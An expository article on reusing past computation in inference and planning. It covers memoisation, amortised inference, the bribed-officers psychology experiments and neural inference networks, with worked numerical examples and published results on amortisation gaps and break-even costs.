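# Reusing past computation to make model building and planning cheaper

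## What reuse of past computation saves and what it costs

Reusing past computation means saving a result and using it later instead of working it out again. A child does this when recalling the multiplication table, a web browser when loading a saved copy of a page, and a driver when taking yesterday's route to work. Computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it under several names, including caching, memoisation and amortisation.

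Reusing past computation matters most to an agent (a person, animal or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) with little time and memory. It must work out what the world is probably like, and then what to do about it. Starting either job from nothing each time can take far more time and memory than the agent has. Reuse reduces the computation needed, but the agent must still compute the result once, store it and find it again, and an old result may be wrong for the new case.

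### Why starting from nothing is expensive

Inference is the job of working out what is probably true. Bayes' rule gives the standard method. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis H, asks how probable the data D would be if H were true, and combines the two:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / Σ P(D | H′) P(H′)

The result is the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after the agent accounts for the evidence. Suppose a coin has a 0.8 probability of being fair, a 0.1 probability of landing heads 90% of the time, and a 0.1 probability of landing tails 90% of the time. It lands heads once. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of heads under that hypothesis gives 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives posterior probabilities of 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02.

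The sum in the denominator can be hard to compute because it runs over every hypothesis. There are three for a coin. Dasgupta's dissertation, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, describes a clinician whose patient may have any combination of N conditions, which makes 2^N hypotheses. Twenty conditions give more than a million, and forty give more than a trillion.

Some problems can be solved without computing the full sum, but there is no known way to avoid it in general. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the classic results on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing which uncertain variables depend directly on which others. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for all of them would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Dagum and Luby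 showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, but in 1997 they gave a fast randomised approximation for networks whose conditional probabilities are not too extreme.

Choosing the best action can be hard even when there are few hypotheses, as Liu (2026) shows in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. Liu fixes a small decision, with finitely many states of the world and actions, and gives the decision maker a full description of the process that turns the true state into a signal, such as the accounting and auditing steps between a firm's condition and its published report. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast procedure picks the best action for every such process, even if the process can emit only two signals. The only exception is when one action is best in every state, so the decision maker can ignore the signal. The difficulty comes from the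 random bits the process uses. Finding out how likely a signal is means counting the strings of bits that produce it, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

Liu's result applies to a single procedure that must work for every possible process, so it does not rule out savings from reuse. An agent that repeatedly faces the same process can do the hard calculation once. If there are two possible signals, it then needs to store only two answers.

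The number of possibilities also explodes in planning, the job of working out what to do. Planning starts from a state, which Gershman's textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* defines as the information about the past that an agent needs to predict or control the future. If the agent cannot observe the state, it can use a posterior over the possible states instead, so planning often needs inference first. A plan is a procedure for choosing actions. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sandcastle. There are four states, depending on whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one.

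With two moves, the builder can choose among four sequences. Digging twice never produces a castle. Building and then digging succeeds with probability 1/4, digging and then building with 3/8, and building twice with 7/16, so building twice is the best fixed sequence. These probabilities are the values of the four plans, though in other problems value usually means the total reward an agent can expect. Each extra move doubles the number of sequences, so with twenty moves there are more than a million.

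Stored values help a great deal here. The value of a state is what the agent can expect from that state onwards, and the Bellman equation writes it in terms of the states that may come next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

R(s) is the reward in state s, π is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and γ is the discount on later rewards. On the beach, with one move left and no castle yet, a state with a moat is worth 1/2 and a state without one is worth 1/4. An agent that has stored these values can average them to get the value of digging first, which is again 3/8. Planning twenty moves takes one small calculation for each combination of four states, two actions and twenty moves, or 160 in all. The agent then knows what to do in whichever state it reaches, which is better than having a fixed sequence of actions.

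But four states is very few. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states, which makes a table of values as impractical as a list of sequences. Littman and his co-authors had shown earlier that, for worlds described by such facts, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete in the general case. This is worse than NP-hardness, because EXP-complete problems provably have no fast general method. In some worlds, every plan that works may be too long to write down.

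### The cost of a model and the cost of using it

All of this assumes that the agent already has a model, meaning either a prior and likelihoods or a list of states and what each action does to them. Dasgupta's dissertation distinguishes "potential knowledge", which an agent has as soon as it has the model, from "realized knowledge", which it has only after doing the computation. Someone who knows the rules of mathematics has potential knowledge of every proof, but realized knowledge of only the few they have worked through.

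Building a model would still be computationally hard even if inference took no computation. Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012) prove in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* that finding a good network structure from data is NP-hard even for a learner with an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers every inference question.

Nagy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Analogy making as amortised model construction*, put both expenses under one budget. If W is the real world and M the agent's simplified model of it, the agent wants the model whose plans earn the most in W, subject to

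C_s(M) + C_c(M, W) ≤ C_max

where C_s is the cost of solving the model, C_c the cost of constructing it and C_max everything the agent can spend. For a robot vacuum cleaner, engineers pay C_c in advance and the robot pays only C_s. A child who meets an email account for the first time pays both. The two costs also trade against each other, because a good model can make the planning trivial and a bad one can make it impossible. An agent that stores only models saves on C_c and still has to plan. If it stores plans along with them, it can save on both.

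### From a table of answers to amortised inference

The simplest way to reuse computation is to store results in a table. Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed building such tables into programming languages so that programs would become more efficient as they ran. Popplestone (1998), in a summary also titled *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, quotes the scheme, which is called memoisation. Every function has a "rule part", which computes the answer, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table. Each time the machine evaluates the function by rule, it adds an entry to the rote part, and it uses whichever part is more convenient at the time. Michie's example was the factorial, which a program can define by multiplying n by the factorial of n − 1. Once a memoised version has computed the factorial of 50, it needs two more multiplications to compute the factorial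 of 52. Michie's table had a fixed limit of 100 entries, so the design already took memory use into account.

Such a table helps only when exactly the same question comes back. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, point out that this is rare, and that most inference algorithms don't use past answers at all. With these algorithms, which they call memoryless, answering a question a second time takes as much computation as the first. People don't work like this. Gershman and Goodman print a well-known picture of blotches in which most viewers struggle to see anything at first. Once viewers have made out the dalmatian, they see it instantly ever after, even though their eyes and heads keep moving and they never face quite the same question twice. Amortised inference addresses this wider problem by using earlier inferences to answer new but related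 questions.

One way to reuse past computation is to fit a function to a table of stored answers. Dasgupta's dissertation describes a learner that solves many inference problems in full, then looks for a pattern linking questions to answers. The learner uses this pattern to guess the answer to a new question immediately, and can improve the guess if it has time. Michie suggested something similar in 1968, when he wrote that the rule for computing answers might modify itself to agree better with the "rote", the table of stored answers. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) describes this approach, called amortisation, as a distributed form of memoisation, with neural networks as the modern case. The guesses are approximate, and with a neural network part of the error is the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by using one network for all observations.

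"Amortised" has an older meaning in computer science that has little to do with storing answers for reuse. Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Computational Complexity*, used the word for a measure of running time: the total time for the worst possible sequence of operations, divided by the number of operations. His example is a stack, a pile where a program adds and removes items only at the top. Each operation removes any number of items and then adds one. In a run of m operations starting with an empty stack, a single operation can take as many as m steps. But the whole run adds only m items, and each can be removed at most once, so the total is at most 2m steps. The amortised time is therefore at most 2 steps per operation. Tarjan also describes this as saving up credits during short operations to use on long ones, and calls the credits "only an accounting device".

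Tarjan's bound holds for any sequence of operations, but amortised inference has no such guarantee because its savings depend on which questions are asked.

Writers on language models have begun to use "amortised inference" even more loosely. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies the term to a short correct answer from a well-trained model, on the grounds that the compute-intensive deliberation took place during training. It adds in a footnote that the technical meaning is narrower.

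### What an agent can store, and the four steps of reuse

Answers are not the only thing worth keeping. Take a commuter who has just started a job across town:

| What the commuter stores | Example | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The journey takes 40 minutes | None, if the question is the same |
| A plan | Take the ten past eight bus to the bridge, then walk | Carrying it out |
| A value | Waiting at the main station usually turns out better than waiting at the side stop | Comparing the options at hand, without looking ahead |
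| An episode | The last time it snowed, the tram got through | Judging whether today is like that day |
| A model | A mental map of streets and lines | Planning a route on it |
| A procedure | How to find connections in a timetable | Running it from start to finish |

When the city closes the bridge, the stored answer and plan become wrong, though they were right when the commuter worked them out. The commuter has to cross one street off the map and plan again, while the timetable procedure works as before. Roughly speaking, the more finished the stored item, the more work it saves and the more easily a change spoils it. Episodes don't fit this pattern well. The memory of the snowy day stays true whatever happens to the bridge, but the commuter may misjudge how closely that day resembles today.

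Whatever the item, reuse takes four steps: store, retrieve, adapt and check.

An agent cannot store everything, and Gershman and Goodman list some of the trade-offs in choosing what to keep. Reusing a complex inference saves more time than reusing a simple one, but storing it takes more memory, and it is not worth keeping if the agent can assemble it from simpler inferences it has already stored. Answers to frequent questions are more worth storing than answers to rare ones.

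Retrieval means finding a stored item that applies to the present problem. The effort this takes, called the match cost, can grow as more items are stored. Researchers have measured it in planning programs that keep large sets of rules.

A plain lookup table does not adapt stored results to a new problem. Nagy and colleagues describe a parent who tells a child that a password is like a key. Much of what the child knows about keys also applies to passwords, such as that only the right one works and that one should guard it and lend it with care. But using a password doesn't involve turning it in a lock, so the child has to work out which new actions correspond to the old ones.

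Reuse then requires checking whether the stored item applies to the current situation. In another example from the same paper, the child has always known chairs as things to sit on, until the child sees one on a pedestal in a museum. The stored item is sound and the child has recognised the chair correctly, but the pedestal changes what one may do with it.

Checking can be nearly as hard as solving. To find out how far a stored posterior Q is from the true one, the agent would seem to need the true one, which is what it wanted to avoid computing. Dasgupta's dissertation sets out a partial way round this. The usual measure of the distance splits into two parts:

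distance = Σ Q(H) log [Q(H) / P(H, D)] + log P(D)

The agent can work out or estimate the first part. The second contains the hard-to-compute sum from Bayes' rule, but it is the same for every Q, so it cancels when the agent compares two candidates. The agent can therefore learn which of two stored posteriors is better, but not whether either is good. Plans are somewhat easier to evaluate, because simulating a single run takes little computation and an agent can simulate many runs and count the successes. Littman and colleagues prove that computing the exact value of even a fixed sequence of actions is very hard when the model is a compact list of facts.

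### When reuse pays

Whether all this is worth the trouble depends on how one weighs effort against results. Resource rationality is the standard that puts both on one scale. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of thinking, out of those that a given brain can carry out, as the one with the highest

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

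Utility measures how good the result is. The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and attention spent on this decision are not available for the next. Finding the best way of thinking may be harder than solving the original problem, which raises a worry about regress. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people need not find it on the spot, because evolution and learning have mostly done so already. They also say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and offer the formula as a tool for building models of the mind.

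A rough account of break-even follows from the same idea. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let c be the cost of solving a query afresh. The agent looks in its store at every query, at a cost r, and the store serves a share h of the queries. A share e of all queries get a wrong answer from the store, and each of these errors costs L. Compared with solving everything afresh,

net saving per query = hc − r − eL

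With c = 10, h = 0.6, r = 1, e = 0.05 and L = 40, the agent saves 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 units per query. If setting up the store took 90 units, the agent recovers them after 30 queries.

If e rises to 0.125, the loss from errors rises from 2 to 5 per query, the saving is 6 − 1 − 5 = 0, and the agent never recovers the 90. The store serves only 60 queries in 100, so about a fifth of its answers are wrong at this error rate. That is enough to cancel the saving because the loss from each error is four times what a fresh solution takes. If errors did less harm, the same store could be well worth having.

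In the same example, checking stored results is worthwhile only at the higher error rate. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of computation per query and catches half of the errors, and the agent then solves those queries afresh. The check reduces the saving slightly at the lower error rate, from 3 to 2.75, but raises it from 0 to 0.875 at the higher rate. An agent should mostly trust stored results that it knows are reliable, but it needs evidence that they are, and without any checks it may not notice that e has gone up.

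Each term depends on the agent's surroundings. Dasgupta argues in a dissertation that amortisation is rational only where similar questions recur, or in other words where h is high enough. Dasgupta also warns that a system tuned to common questions will make mistakes on unusual ones, so a change in the questions can lower h and raise e together. Tarjan objected to average-case analysis of algorithms because its assumptions about probabilities may be false, and the same objection applies to this formula because h and e are forecasts.

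Building the store carries a similar risk, because the store may become outdated before it saves as much computation as it took to build. If the world changes after 20 queries, the agent in the example has saved only 60 of the 90 units it used for setup, and it may have to repeat the setup. Scientists who fit mathematical models of the mind to data have this problem. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) explains that amortised methods put most of the computation into an initial phase of simulation and training, which produces a network tied to one model specification. Researchers often revise their assumptions, and they would normally have to train again each time. The paper's system, CogFormerV2, trains across a whole space of possible models, so a revised assumption need not require a new network. This presumably makes the initial training take more computation, and it saves computation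 overall only for someone who tries enough of those models.

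## People who reuse an earlier inference: the bribed-officers experiments

Psychologists cannot observe a stored posterior directly, so they have to rely on the answers people give and the time they take. Gershman and Goodman ran two online experiments in which people answered a series of related questions about probability. They expected that if people reused earlier inferences, a person's answer to a large question would depend on that person's own earlier answer to a smaller question contained in it, and the large question would take less time if the smaller one came first.

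### The officers and the questions

Both experiments used the same story. A general commands two middle officers, one of whom commands two subordinates. An enemy is trying to bribe all five. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their direct superior defects, and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. For each question, participants saw what some of the officers had done and guessed whether another had defected.

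Two of the six questions matter most. The sub-question was about the middle officer with subordinates, given what those subordinates had done. The target question was about the general, given what the same two subordinates and the other middle officer had done. One group answered the sub-question third, before the target question, and the other group answered it last.

Suppose both subordinates defect. Without any evidence, their superior is as likely to defect as to stay loyal. Two defections have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 under a defecting superior and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under a loyal one, so the answer to the sub-question is

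p = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845

Now suppose the other middle officer has defected too. The subordinates' behaviour bears on the general only through their own superior, so p already contains everything the subordinates can contribute. If that superior defected, the probability that the general and the other middle officer both defected is 0.49, and the probability that the other middle officer defected at all is 0.58. If the superior stayed loyal, the same two probabilities are 0.21 and 0.42. Weighting them by p gives

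P(general defects) = [0.49p + 0.21(1 − p)] / [0.58p + 0.42(1 − p)] = 0.4466 / 0.5552 = 0.804

Recomputing the whole problem from the five officers gives 0.1295 / 0.1610, which is also 0.804. Reuse loses no accuracy here because of how the model is layered. *Human confidence judgments reflect reliability-based hierarchical integration of contextual information* explains that in layered models like this one, a reasoner can do small local calculations and pass on only their results.

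The example also shows why Gershman and Goodman would rather store simple inferences than the larger ones built from them. With the stored 0.845, a person can quickly work out that the general defects with probability 0.638 if nobody knows what the other middle officer did, and that the other middle officer defects with probability 0.555. The 0.804 took more work to compute, but it has fewer uses and can be recomputed from the 0.845 in one step. Gershman and Goodman expect that balancing memory against computing time will be subtle, and suggest resource-rational analysis as a way to find the best balance.

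### Experiment 1: do the answers depend on each other?

For the first experiment, Gershman and Goodman recruited 146 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and put 73 in each group. Participants guessed "defect" or "loyal" and then set a slider to show how confident they were. The experimenters turned each response into a probability, counting a guess made with minimum confidence as 0.5. The average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct posteriors.

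They then replaced the correct value in the calculation with each person's own answer to the sub-question, and compared the result with that person's answer to the target question. With the evidence supposed above, someone who said 0.6 for the middle officer should say about 0.73 for the general, and someone who said 0.95 should say about 0.83.

The correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.28 when the sub-question came first. When it came later, the correlation was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The predictions were also further from the actual answers when the sub-question came later.

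As a control, Gershman and Goodman repeated the analysis with a question that had the same structure as the target question but no sub-question among the other five. They found no significant correlation in either group. This is some evidence that people weren't just leaving the slider near its last position, although the paper reports no test of whether the control and target correlations differ.

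A correlation of 0.28 is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. Some weakness is expected because the calculation shrinks differences. Raising the first answer from 0.5 to 1 raises the second only from 0.70 to 0.845, and a carelessly placed slider could easily hide that change. Gershman and Goodman also simulated a reasoner that estimates each probability from a few dozen random samples and reuses the estimate. Its answers to the target question correlated strongly with the predictions, while its answers to the control question did not. But Gershman and Goodman warn that noise in people's responses could hide the effect. The result could therefore mean that most people reuse inferences and report them noisily, or that only a few people reuse them.

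It is also unclear why the order of the questions matters. A person who answers the target question first may well work out the probability for the middle officer in doing so, and could then recall it for the sub-question, but the data show no sign of this. Gershman and Goodman guess that there are several ways to answer the target question, and that people are more likely to go through the middle officer when they already have that answer. They say this needs more research.

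### Experiment 2: are the answers faster?

The second experiment used the same questions in the same two orders, but people now pressed a key for "defect" or "loyal" as fast as they could and gave no confidence rating. Gershman and Goodman measured how much faster each person was on the target question than on the control question:

facilitation = log(time on control question) − log(time on target question)

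Someone who took six seconds to answer the control question and four to answer the target question would score about 0.41. The group that had already answered the sub-question had a significantly higher median score than the other group, and only its median was significantly above zero.

Gershman and Goodman recruited 134 people but analysed only the 103 who answered "defect", the more likely answer, to the target question. Excluding the others is a reasonable way to avoid mixing careful answers with mistaken ones, but the order of the questions may affect who answers "defect". For example, if seeing the sub-question first helped some slower reasoners reach "defect", the two remaining groups would differ in more than question order.

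Practice could also explain the faster answers, because people often speed up on the second of two similar questions. In *Question order effects*, a survey experiment on political solidarity with Germany and Europe, people took 16 seconds over the first question and 8 or 9 over the second, whichever came first. The group that could reuse the sub-question met the target question after the control question, so its faster answers to the target question are not strong evidence by themselves. The comparison between groups is better evidence, but how much better depends on which question was the target. The bribed-officers paper labels it E in the results and F in some other places. Question E came fifth in both orders, so both groups had equal practice. If the target was F, practice could produce the whole difference, because F came last for the group that could reuse the sub-question and third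 for the other.

The evidence of a speed-up is clearer for skills that people practise for years. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, reviews studies of children learning to add. At first they count, and the time they take grows with the smaller of the two numbers. By the age of ten they recall some of the answers, and the size of the numbers matters much less. A child who had only learned to count faster would still take longer over 7 + 6 than over 7 + 2. But these children are recalling answers to the exact sums they have done before, which is plain memoisation. The bribed-officers experiments test the harder case, where the old answer is only part of the new one.

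### Reuse or a wish to be consistent?

People may also stand by an earlier answer because they don't want to contradict themselves. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, asked 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. Of these, 28 first wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615, and gave a final answer. The average was useful information, since only 5 of the 28 first estimates had been closer to the true number. Yet the final answers of those 28 people were on average 464 peas further from 2,615, and 512 further from the true number, than the other participants' answers.

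The same wish could affect the officers experiment. A participant who has just said the middle officer will almost certainly defect may feel odd expressing doubt about the general. The control question doesn't rule this out, because a participant's answer to it would not contradict anything they had already said about part of that question.

A wish for consistency should produce a correlation in either order, though, and people who answered the target question first showed none. This asymmetry is only limited evidence for reuse, because survey researchers have found the same pattern where nobody is calculating a probability. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, asked students how happy they were with their dating and with life in general. The two answers had a correlation of 0.16 when the general question came first and 0.55 when the dating question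 came first. When they asked instead how often the students went on dates, putting that question first raised the correlation from −0.12 to 0.66. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* reports that answers to general questions commonly shift after specific ones, while answers to specific questions stay fairly stable.

Strack and his co-authors explain their result by proposing that thinking about dating makes a student more likely to consider it when judging life as a whole. Similarly, someone who has just thought about one branch of the hierarchy may give it more weight when judging the general, without having stored any probability. Gershman suggests that order effects in surveys may be related to the way people carry over results between separate inference problems. If so, the survey findings may also be cases of reuse.

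People in the peas study stuck to an estimate they had stated in front of someone, so an experiment could separate these explanations by having participants work out the middle officer's probability privately and report nothing. A stored inference should still make the target question faster to answer, while a wish to stand by a stated answer should have much less influence. Gershman and Goodman raise other relevant questions, such as whether older inferences are less likely to be reused, whether stored inferences interfere with one another, and whether reminders can prompt people to use a particular one. All three effects would be expected if the inferences are ordinary memories.

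### Stored inferences and stored examples

Psychologists had already linked reasoning to memory through exemplar models, in which a person stores examples and judges a new case by its similarity to them. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* proposes that people make the same comparison to decide whether they have seen an item before and whether it shares a property with items they know. Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) argue in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference* that such a process can perform some forms of Bayesian inference.

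*Are we really Bayesian?* shows how this could work in a task where people guess the position of a hidden coin from the splashes it made. The model draws a few remembered coin positions x and weights each by how probable the splashes D would be if the coin were there:

estimate = Σ x P(D | x) / Σ P(D | x)

If the remembered positions are 2, 4 and 9, and the splashes have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 under them, the estimate is 0.6 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.9. The remembered positions serve as a prior because common positions turn up in memory more often.

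This model stores observations and repeats the inference for every new set of splashes, whereas a person who reuses an inference stores the conclusion. Storing the conclusion saves more work when it applies, and lets the person combine it with other conclusions, old or new, as in the step from the middle officer to the general. But a remembered coin position can help with any later set of splashes, while the 0.845 applies to only one pattern of evidence. The participants in the officers experiments had learned the probabilities from instructions, so they had no past officers to compare with. To reason as an exemplar model describes, they would have had to imagine some.

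The officers experiments don't measure how much computation people saved, but a simulation gives an idea of what is possible. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) describes a model that tries to infer the hidden situation behind its observations. Its designers added a memory that stores pairs of observations and inferred situations. The model starts using this memory once the stored answers agree with full inference, and returns to full inference when its prediction errors become too high. It skipped 96.2% of full inferences and still reproduced the human data. It needed full inference mostly at the first two changes when situations came in long blocks, and mostly at the start when they were mixed together.

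High prediction error is a convenient signal because measuring it doesn't require working out the right answer first, but it comes only after a bad prediction. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* lists situations where fresh inference is likely to be worth the effort from the outset: when the scene is new, the image is unclear, or accuracy is especially important.

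### Belief bias as a by-product of learned inference

People may also use many past inferences to learn a general way of answering new questions, as a trained neural network does. Gershman argues this could explain belief bias, the tendency to reason less accurately about things that seem implausible. Bayes' rule works the same way whatever the numbers describe. But in a study by Cohen and colleagues that he reviews, people reasoning about medical tests departed much further from the rule when the numbers were hard to believe, such as a test that wrongly flags 80% of healthy people or a 50% base rate for pneumonia.

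Gershman's explanation is limited capacity. A learned method cannot be accurate for every combination of numbers, so it becomes accurate for the combinations that a person sees often. Suppose someone mostly sees cases where two diagnoses are equally common and a test result favours one of them by nine to one. The probability of the favoured diagnosis is always 0.9 in these cases, so the person can ignore how common the diagnoses are. If the favoured diagnosis then has a base rate of only 10%, the correct probability is 0.5, but the learned shortcut still gives 0.9.

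People might also do badly with implausible numbers because they don't believe them and substitute their own. A training experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, which Gershman also describes, is harder to explain this way. Some participants practised on problems where only the evidence was informative, and learned to neglect the base rates. Others practised on problems where only the base rates were informative, and made errors when the evidence mattered. The two groups then gave different answers to the same test problems.

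## Neural networks trained to answer inference questions

A neural network trained for inference is easier to study than the participants in Dasgupta's training experiment, because nobody could look inside the participants to see what they had learned from their practice problems. Researchers can measure how long a network takes to train and to answer, and on small problems they can compare each answer with the exact posterior. Scientists also use these networks to fit models of mouse behaviour, human decisions and colliding black holes, which has produced plenty of evidence about how the networks fail.

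### Training on simulated examples

An inference network learns from made-up data. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, present a software library for the method and illustrate it with a small problem. Ten numbers come from a bell curve, and the task is to infer the curve's mean and spread. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a mean and a spread at random from the prior.
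2. Generate ten numbers from the bell curve with that mean and spread.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, keeping each set of numbers together with the mean and spread behind it.
4. Feed each set of numbers into the network, which returns a probability distribution over means and spreads. Score this by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true values, which are on record because the program chose them.
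5. Adjust the network's connections to raise the average score.
6. Feed in ten real numbers. The network returns an approximate posterior in one pass, without further training.

In most applications a second network first condenses the observation into a short list of summary numbers.

The coin from the first section shows why this produces posteriors. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 flips, picking the fair coin 800 times and each of the biased coins 100 times. On average, 500 of these flips land heads: 400 from the fair coin, 90 from the coin that favours heads and 10 from the coin that favours tails. Given "heads" as input, a network gets the best average score by returning probabilities of 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02 for the three coins, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule gives. The program never had to calculate the sum in the rule's denominator, because the simulations already contained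 the possibilities in the right proportions.

The method also works without a formula for the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. It needs only a program that can generate data, so researchers call it simulation-based inference. Many scientific simulators involve so many random steps that nobody can compute the likelihood of an outcome.

The idea of training a network to do inference goes back at least to the Helmholtz machine, which Dayan, Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995. One network generates observations from hidden causes, and another infers causes from observations. In a "sleep" phase, the first network generates observations and the second learns to recover their causes. In a "wake" phase, the second infers causes for real observations, and the first learns from these. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013), Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman started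 from an existing model. They used simulated runs of it to learn to infer causes from effects, then corrected the results with a slower sampling method.

In the same year, Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, which learns a model and an inference network together from real data. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) puts this approach, amortised variational inference, in a separate class from networks trained on simulated pairs. But its mathematics helps explain the errors of both approaches.

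### The lower bound and the two gaps

A variational autoencoder describes each observation x, such as an image, by a few hidden variables z. Let p be the model's probabilities and q(z | x) the posterior that the inference network returns. Then

log p(x) = Σ q(z | x) log [p(x, z) / q(z | x)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

This is the formula for the distance between posteriors from the first section, rearranged. The left side is the logarithm of the hard-to-compute sum from Bayes' rule. The sum on the right, called the lower bound, averages the logarithm of a ratio over the causes that are likely under the network's posterior. A program can estimate it because it can compute both parts of the ratio. The last term, the KL divergence, is the distance itself. It is never negative and is zero only when the network's posterior is the true one.

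Suppose a network still returns the prior probabilities, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, after a coin flip lands heads. The ratios for the three coins are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 and 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The average of their logarithms, weighted by the network's probabilities, gives a lower bound of −0.795. The true log probability of heads is log 0.5 = −0.693, so the divergence is 0.102. The true value depends only on the model and the observation, so adjusting the network to raise the lower bound reduces the divergence by the same amount.

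The divergence has two sources, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate. An inference network can return only distributions from a certain family, such as a separate bell curve for each hidden variable. Let L[q] be the lower bound for the network's answer and L[q*] the lower bound for the best member of the family for this particular observation. Then

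log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortisation gap. Suppose the true value is −85, the best distribution in the family gives −87, and the network's answer gives −90. The approximation gap is then 2, and only a richer family of distributions can reduce it. The amortisation gap is 3, and it exists because one network has to handle every observation. Searching for the best distribution for this one observation could remove it.

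Cremer and colleagues carried out such a search for up to 1,000 training images from each of three collections. With the bell-curve family, they found these gaps:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Amortisation caused about half of the error on the easiest images and most of it on the hardest. A model trained with a richer family had an approximation gap of 1.60 on the photographs, but its amortisation gap was 42.12, so the total fell only from 52.22 to 43.72.

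A larger inference network helped somewhat, reducing the amortisation gap on the clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues, however, that a network with too much capacity fits its training observations closely and does worse on new ones. The two findings are compatible because Cremer and colleagues measured these gaps on training images.

Another remedy is to use the network's answer as a starting point and refine it for a single observation, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests. Refinement uses up some of the time that the network saved, so it makes most sense for answers that are likely to be poor, but these are difficult to identify.

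### Sending doubtful cases to slower sampling

In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) propose a series of checks that determine how much computation each data set gets. Their fallback is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that step through possible parameter values and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC is slow and starts over for every new data set, but statisticians use it as the standard for judging faster methods.

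After training the network and testing it on simulated data, Li and colleagues put each real data set through up to three steps:

- **The network's answer.** The program measures how far the data set's summary numbers lie from the centre of the training simulations. It accepts the network's answer unless the distance is greater than for 95% of the simulations.
- **Reweighting.** The program draws parameter values from the network's posterior and weights each by the ratio p(x, z)/q(z | x), where z now stands for the parameters. In the coin example, the weights 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 turn the network's wrong answer of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into the correct 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02. In larger problems this fails if a few draws carry almost all the weight. The program therefore estimates how extreme the largest weights are, and rejects the result if this measure, called Pareto-k, exceeds 0.7.
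- **MCMC.** The program runs 2,048 short chains, starting from the network's draws. It accepts the result if groups of chains with different starting points have reached nearly the same distribution, which it judges by a statistic called R-hat.

Li and colleagues tested this on four problems. The extreme-value data came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, to imitate a mismatch with reality. The yes-or-no data came from the same distribution as the training data. The other two datasets were real measurements of mice judging visual stimuli and of people's response times in an online test.

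| Problem | Data sets | Network accepted | Reweighting accepted | MCMC accepted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 |
| Mouse judgements | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 |

The network's answer passed for 85% of the mouse data sets and 90% of the human ones, but for only 52% of the data sets with the deliberate mismatch.

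The mouse data give a clear break-even point. Training took 6 minutes, including the simulations and tests. Li and colleagues estimate that running MCMC on all 8,526 data sets would have taken 2,217 minutes, or 15.6 seconds each. Their three steps took about 30 minutes, or 0.2 seconds each. The saving is therefore about 15.4 seconds per data set, and

360 seconds of training / 15.4 seconds saved ≈ 24 data sets

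The workflow took 37 minutes for the whole collection instead of 37 hours. The same calculation gives break-even points of about 12 data sets for the yes-or-no problem, 41 for extreme values and 116 for human decisions.

These figures count only one round of training. Li and colleagues warn that a difficult model may need many rounds before the network is good enough. Ten rounds would raise the break-even point for the mouse data to about 234 data sets, which is still a small part of the collection. A researcher with only a few dozen data sets would then do better to use MCMC from the start.

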